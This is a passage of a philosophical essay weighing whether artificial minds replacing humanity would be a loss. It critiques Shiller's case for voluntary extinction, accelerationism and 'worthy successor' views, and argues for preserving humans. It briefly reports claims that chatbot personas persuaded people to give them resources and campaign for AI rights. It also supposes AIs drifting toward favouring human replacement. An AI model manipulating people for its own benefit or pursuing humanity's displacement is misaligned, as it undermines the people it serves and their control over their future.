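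Copying makes the test harder to apply, because no ordinary human can do anything similar. If an upload made ten thousand copies of himself a week before an election, each copy might be a person, with as strong a claim as anyone to protection from harm. Yet the other residents could reasonably object to his winning the election this way. The council could make all new adult residents wait a few years before they vote, whether they had moved there or been created by copying. This would put the copies at a disadvantage for a while, but it wouldn't imply that they mattered less.

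The pre-emptive attack that Annas describes fails the test, because we don't kill ordinary people on the grounds that others like them might one day become dangerous. Strict conditions on *creating* a being with overwhelming power are much easier to justify, because a being that doesn't exist yet has no rights to violate. Once it exists and has done nothing wrong, the townspeople can still ask it to accept supervision, as they would ask anyone with that much power. But they should be prepared to explain their reasons and to listen if it has a better idea.

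## Would it be a loss if minds without human traits replaced us?

Suppose that two hundred years from now the woman's town is thriving. Its residents are clever, healthy and fond of one another, but none of them is a human being. The humans might have disappeared in any of three ways:

- The new residents killed them.
- The humans changed themselves, one procedure at a time, until they were minds of the new kind.
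- The humans raised artificial children instead of human ones, grew old and died.

The first history contains a terrible crime and the third contains no killing, but the town could be exactly the same today whichever is true. So we can't use the wrongness of killing to decide whether it is good that these residents live there instead of humans.

### Killing, changing and having no children

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and their technology is far better than ours. He thinks we should stop them if we can, and that calling this speciesist would be as strange as calling a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He argues that aliens who want to kill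 us aren't as superior as they think, and that people have basic rights to life, liberty and property regardless of who is more advanced.

He is right that we could defend ourselves. But his last remark applies only to the aliens who want to kill us. Their grandchildren might be gentle and ashamed of what happened, just as many people today live good lives on land their ancestors took by murder. Those lives still have value, though they don't excuse the murders.

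In the second history, the town still has its old inhabitants, provided the procedures preserved them, which is uncertain if they became uploads. In that case, if anything has been lost, it is human traits rather than people. Alexander doubts that humans and AI will merge in this way unless someone makes a special effort. Surgeons could already implant swords in people's arms, but doing so would be a terrible idea. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program working alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time people can merge with AI, the AI will do better without them.

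This is a good reason to doubt that merged people would keep up with pure AI. But the woman's neighbour didn't become an upload to outcompete anyone. People might merge with machines to live longer or understand more, even if they still lagged behind pure AI.

In the third history, nobody is killed or changed, but how voluntary it is depends on the choices people have. If artificial residents bought up all the land and a young couple could no longer afford a home with room for a baby, the couple would have been pushed out without violence. To ask only about the value of the result, we have to suppose that anyone who wanted a human child could have had one.

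### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should choose something like the third history. His argument has five steps:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including being conscious and falling in love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that evolution gave us, such as cruelty, impossible desires and bodies that decay.
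3. The Earth's resources are limited, and the same land, energy and materials would support better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
4. When we could make future generations much better off without giving up very much ourselves, we ought to do it, even if different individuals would then exist.
5. Humanity could come to an end at a low cost to the people alive at the time.

He concludes that once we can make creatures whose lives are much better than ours, we should bring about our own extinction and leave them the resources. He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial children for company. He doesn't want to stop anyone from having a human child, and he leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or just "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

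The fourth step is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller defends it by starting from a principle that most people accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves a little when that makes life much worse for future generations. His example is pollution. A pollution policy affects where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. Suppose that if we go on polluting, the people of 2200 will have lives worth 4 out of 10, and if we stop, different people will have lives worth 7. The people whose lives are worth 4 can't say that we made them worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed. If polluting is still wrong, the reason seems to be that we chose a lower level of well-being when a higher one was available. Shiller infers that we have the same kind of reason to choose 9 over 7.

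He adds that almost any large policy will both help and harm future people, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

His argument is persuasive when both futures contain human beings, as in the pollution example. But that example can't show that well-being is all that matters when one future contains no humans. A person can consistently think that we should leave our descendants the best world we can and also that we should have descendants.

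She can also question the fifth step. Shiller judges how bad extinction would be mainly by how comfortable and happy the last humans would be. The Routleys' environmentalist, who tries to save a wilderness he never expects to see, would be just as comfortable if someone bulldozed it, but he would have lost something he cared about. If most people care about the survival of humanity in the same way, even a painless extinction would be a great loss to them. Shiller thinks this attachment resembles well-known biases in favour of one's own sex or race, so he would presumably give it little weight. But then he needs to show that the attachment is a mistake, and the five steps don't do that.

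### Would a few humans be enough?

Shiller considers the objection that imperfections make our lives better. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures imperfections too, making them die, gamble, or repeatedly fail to find love because they are neurotic. It would also be remarkable luck if humans already had the best mix of faults. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a life needs some limits, though a creature might be troubled to learn that its designers had chosen its faults for its own good.

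Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller expects that starting from scratch will be easier than repairing a body that didn't evolve to be repaired. Even perfected humans would need farmland and a lot of space. Both forecasts may be true, but someone who cares about humanity could reasonably accept slower or more expensive improvement to preserve it.

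The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. We protect gorillas and blue whales, although we don't think their lives are better than ours. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than people, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

This concession weakens his conclusion. If humans kept 1% of the Earth's resources, the artificial population would still have 99%. Reducing that small human population to zero would therefore add very little to total well-being, and it would destroy everything that only humans can carry on. So even if all five steps are sound, they support a much smaller human population rather than extinction.

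Shiller's reasoning is also hard to limit to replacing humans. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much and artificial creatures would use the resources better. The same reasoning would apply to the artificial creatures as soon as somebody designed a better model. If a better one appeared every thirty years, each generation would have to be replaced by strangers instead of having children like itself. Shiller could say that this would end once lives were as good as they could be, but nobody would know when that was. If we want a world in which anyone can pass on a way of life, we have to let some people keep one that is less than the best.

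### A purpose for the universe

Some people welcome replacement because they think it would serve a purpose larger than anyone's well-being. Ted Chu, for example, hopes that humanity will create "cosmic beings" to carry evolution forward. Another example comes from effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes the movement's best-known advocate, who writes as Beff Jezos. Jezos claims that matter tends to reorganise itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and he wants to help this process along.

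Blackford objected to Chu that nothing makes such a purpose binding on people who don't care about it, and the objection is even stronger against Jezos. Suppose Jezos is right about the physics. A forest fire also turns a great deal of stored energy into entropy, but nobody ought to start one for that reason. Our help is unnecessary if the process is inevitable, and if it isn't, the physics doesn't settle whether we should help it along.

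Chu could instead say that we should create cosmic beings because their lives would be good. That is a much better reason, but it is Shiller's argument and has the same difficulties.

Such a purpose would not require humanity to end, either. Blackford describes a 1929 manifesto by the scientist J. D. Bernal, who expected people to disagree about transforming themselves and thought humanity would split into one part that developed "a fully balanced humanity" and another that went beyond it. If there is room for both, someone who wants cosmic beings can have them without everyone else having to disappear.

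### May we simply prefer humanity?

According to *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, the philosopher Robert Adams suggested in 1979 that we can legitimately prefer humanity's continuation to its replacement by another species, even if that species would be more excellent. On this view, the preference is permissible but not required.

A comparison with parents makes the suggestion plausible. A couple aren't prejudiced if they want a child of their own rather than a cleverer one to adopt. If partiality for humanity is justified, it might give all of us a similar permission. Shiller could accept much of this, since he allows that a right to reproductive freedom may let people choose what kind of children to have. He would still say that stepping aside is more generous.

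We can think that the end of humanity would be a loss without thinking that it would make the world worse overall. A language, for example, can die without anyone suffering, as the last speakers' grandchildren grow up with a more widely used language and live good lives in it. People can mourn the old language because nobody will ever fully understand its songs and jokes again, without believing that it was better than others. It is acceptable for them to pay for schools to keep it alive, even though the money could do more good elsewhere, but not to attack people who speak the new one.

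If admirable successors quietly replaced humans, we would lose something in the same sense, on a much larger scale. How bad this would be for the last humans would depend partly on what the successors cared about. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning. Part of his argument concerns the "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after we die. For example, the woman might spend her old age compiling a dictionary of her town's dialect. The work might seem pointless if nobody would ever open it. Artificial readers could give it a point, but only if they were curious about how people used to talk. So Danaher's argument works best for successors who share some of our traits.

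The writer Erik Hoel asks for more than this. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, he says the most neglected long-term goal is keeping humanity human. He takes it as an axiom that whether we should attribute moral worth to a future depends on whether we find it recognisable.

Hoel's axiom seems too strict. Alexander points out that James Joyce's *Ulysses* is art even though a caveman couldn't have understood it. A caveman who followed the axiom would have dismissed most of modern life, including parts he would have enjoyed. The axiom is more useful as a warning about sacrifice. If we can't tell whether a future would be good, we have little reason to give up our own for it.

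### The traits without the species

Alexander describes two futures with AI, one he could accept and one he would oppose. In the first, AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while, and some of them merge. The AIs and cyborgs then settle the galaxy, where they make art, argue about philosophy, squabble over politics and remember us fondly. In the second, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no experiences, makes no art and does science only to improve its paperclip technology. Few or no humans remain in either future, so his preference for the first shows that he cares about certain traits much more than about the species.

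The essay *It's OK to be biased towards humans* seems to take the opposite view. It criticizes an assumption that people on both sides of arguments about AI tend to share, that AIs would deserve the same treatment as humans if they had some human-like ability. One side says they have it, and the other denies it. The essay argues instead that AIs may well have human-like abilities but still aren't human, and that nobody needs a further reason for putting humans first. Otherwise, anyone who says that humans matter because of their intelligence will have to make way for the first machine that is more intelligent.

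That is a fair warning against reducing human worth to a single ability. But the essay then explains that it uses "human" to mean certain "people-y qualities", which are hard to define. Some animals have them to a degree, and a race of peaceful, artistic aliens would have them too. On this reading, the essay's position is close to Alexander's, because a successor with those qualities would deserve the same concern as the aliens.

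These qualities are vague, so people can easily redefine them whenever an AI seems to qualify, which Hayward would call moving the goalposts. But they can still be real, just as friendship is real even though most people can't define it.

In the discussion under the essay, one reader proposes that the test for deserving moral concern is the capacity to suffer. Someone replies by imagining an AI that suffers unless it can take the Earth apart. This example is a problem for the proposal only if deserving moral concern entitles a being to get what it wants. We could want to relieve the AI's suffering, perhaps by altering it, and still refuse to let it take the Earth apart. Similarly, an AI could have full moral status without any claim to replace us.

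The future could also go badly if we kept most human traits but lost one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has argued that value is fragile because a future missing one component of human values might be worth almost nothing. A man who cares about tidiness and comfort probably has a pleasant house, but if he cared only about tidiness, he might throw out the chairs. A powerful mind that lacked one of our concerns could likewise remove things we value from the world, even if we approved of everything it did care about.

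But losing some human traits would matter more than losing others, just as leaving flour out of a cake matters more than leaving out vanilla. To know how fragile the future is, we have to consider each trait separately.

### Which traits should a successor keep?

We can test whether we value a trait for its own sake by imagining a distant civilisation that has never heard of us and whose members lack the trait. If we would be sorry that they lack it, we value it for its own sake. If we would mind only when our own successors lacked it, we value it at least partly because it is ours.

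Consciousness passes this test easily. If the distant civilisation turned out to consist of machines that felt nothing, most of us would think there was nobody there to be pleased for. Alexander says it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared forever. He hopes any mind clever enough to outcompete us will be conscious, but fears that consciousness may accompany only a few of the many ways to process information, in which case competition could eliminate it.

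Shiller admits that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that an artificial mind was conscious. He replies that this leaves the moral question untouched, because we might learn more. However, it makes a large difference to what we should do in the meantime. Suppose that a human future has a value of 1, and that a future with only successors has a value of 3 if they are conscious and 0 if they aren't:

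| Who gets the Earth's resources | If the successors are conscious | If they feel nothing | Average, if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successors get everything | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Humans keep a tenth | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1.45 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that keeping some humans would give up very little on average and would never leave a world with nobody in it. Waiting until we know whether our successors could feel anything could be better still. If they might flourish for a million years, a century's delay would take away only a ten-thousandth of that time.

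Love is almost as strong a candidate. We would be sorry to hear that no one in the distant civilisation cared about anyone else. Their love wouldn't have to come with jealousy, marriage or a preference for blood relations. It is less clear whether they would need to love some individuals more than others. If they were equally kind to everyone, no one would have a best friend, but no one would be lonely, and a person who had spent years alone might think that a good exchange. Most of us would still miss being special to somebody. By contrast, our successors' fond memories of us, as in Alexander's first story, matter only because they are about us.

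Alexander would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly distinct individuals. He notes that AI already runs as millions of separate instances, but suspects that they might work together more like a hive mind than a nation. Having many minds isn't enough if they are all alike, since copies of one person would have little to tell each other. Shiller agrees that something would be lost if we filled the Earth with identical creatures, however good their lives were. Individuality seems to matter largely because other goods require it. Having a conversation, falling in love and changing your mind in an argument all require someone else who sees things differently. A single enormous mind might have some of these goods if its parts could really disagree.

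Art and curiosity are harder to judge, because they might survive for the wrong reasons. Alexander points out that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics. But people may make art partly to show off, and our love of music may be a side effect of other features of the brain, so successors built to pursue one goal might have neither. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* argues that a book of marvellous theorems floating in an empty universe would be worthless without a human to read it, but the example shows only that the book needs a reader, who need not be human. We would be glad to learn that the distant civilisation had composers whose music we could never follow, as long as somebody enjoyed it.

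Bach's music is a different case. If our successors kept every recording of it but never played them, we would regret it partly because the music is beautiful and partly because it is ours. We might reasonably ask them to keep listening, but calling their lives worthless if they preferred something else would go too far.

Humour depends heavily on human limits. We laugh at people who forget names, fall off chairs and make elaborate plans that go wrong, and minds that never blundered would have little reason to laugh at themselves. A civilisation without jokes could still be admirable, even if it didn't appeal to most of us, so humour seems desirable rather than essential. But laughing at oneself also helps a person notice that she may be wrong, so we would have good reason to worry about very powerful successors who took themselves entirely seriously.

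All of these traits could exist without human DNA. If the town's new residents have them, the end of the human species there is more like the death of the old language than like the paperclips. But nobody yet knows how to make sure artificial minds would have all of these traits, or how to check whether they do.

### The dispute over AI successors

According to a news report that Alexander quotes, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. People now use "successionism" for the view that AI should take over from humanity, but the term covers both the proposal that humans hand over important decisions and the proposal that they cease to exist.

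Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs once they are aligned with human aims, coherent and well tested, and favours AIs whose values shift as they reflect. People could go on living under this arrangement, deferring to AIs as patients defer to doctors. But an AI whose values can change might come to agree with Shiller that artificial minds should replace us. Anyone who wants to hand over decisions without risking replacement should leave a few to humans, including whether to have human children.

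*Longtermist EA's hidden human bias* criticises effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, for assuming that human survival is overwhelmingly important. The assumption needs a defence, but the defence needn't give humans a special status. We can't undo extinction, so even someone who is neutral between humans and AIs has reason to keep both until she knows much more about AIs.

Daniel Faggella has done much to publicise the idea of a "worthy successor", which he was already discussing on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). His own podcast, The Trajectory, has a long series of interviews about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". This implies that some would not deserve to, so Faggella isn't saying that any powerful AI will do, but he has high hopes for the right one. Kulveit quotes him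 describing AI that would be above man "as man is above rodents", and saying that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth.

Someone who calls people dumb apes and says that wiser beings deserve to take over doesn't necessarily hate people. Blackford defends transhumanists against a similar accusation, pointing out that someone can be dissatisfied with human nature without feeling hatred or contempt. Calling people dumb apes does sound contemptuous, but an unkind remark doesn't refute the proposal. The claim that wiser beings deserve to take over is a bigger problem. A woman who plays the piano badly doesn't have to give her piano to a better pianist. Similarly, a being could be far wiser than we are without being entitled to run our affairs, and we would still need a reason to let it.

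Joe Carlsmith, an adviser at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, suggests a less drastic kind of successor. Faggella's interview with him on The Trajectory is titled *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*. If the successor is a civilisation rather than a single superior being, ordinary people could belong to it.

Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but he mainly tries to explain why it spreads. People who build AI usually know the arguments that AI could end human control, but they also want to think of themselves as good. A story in which humanity's replacement is noble or inevitable removes the discomfort of this tension by making the builders heroes on the right side of history. Such stories are easy to put together from existing ideas, for example that humans are cruel, that AIs are our children, or that nobody can stop progress.

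This may well be why some people find the view attractive. But, as with disgust at uploading, that alone doesn't discredit it, and Shiller's five steps are no weaker if a programmer finds them comforting. A similar explanation could apply to the other side, since anyone who is afraid of becoming obsolete will want to hear that humans are irreplaceable. Kulveit's explanation is most useful as a warning to people who notice that the conclusion suits them.

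In an appendix, he lists some direct objections to successionism, and these do more to weaken it. The best is that its defenders often switch between a modest claim, that some kind of succession might one day be good, and an ambitious one, that the kinds we are likely to get if we do nothing will be good. Shiller's argument supports only the modest claim, because he assumes that we could choose every trait our successors had.

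Kulveit also warns against mistaking an AI's persuasiveness for moral insight, even if it argues brilliantly that it should inherit the Earth. He says some versions of ChatGPT's personality have already persuaded people to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights. He adds that humans could become much wiser, both individually and together, and should do so before deciding whether to hand over to anyone.

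His appeal to our ancestors is less convincing. He says going extinct would betray the generations who suffered to get us here, but many of them suffered for kingdoms and religions we feel no duty to restore. He also argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would mainly have to come about by force or trickery. That is a strong objection to replacing people against their will. It doesn't apply to the third history, in which people gradually come to want something else, unless the AIs talked them into it.

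Some people think the argument is pointless because humans will lose either way. In one reader's summary of *Varieties of Doom*, another essay in this debate, ordinary humans can't compete, so the choice is between strange transhumans and strange AI. Perhaps humans can't compete for jobs or in a war. But a frail man of ninety can't compete with his neighbours either, and he keeps his house because the law protects him and enough people want it to. Whether anything would protect humans in the same way once AIs were much more powerful depends a great deal on what the AIs are like.

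Alexander concludes that the work needed to create a successor we could be proud of is the same work that would let us trust it with the final decision about humanity. Kind and wise AIs should be willing to live beside the woman's grandchildren, so if the AIs in her town insist that there must not be any, she has good reason to doubt that they are as kind and wise as their admirers hope.
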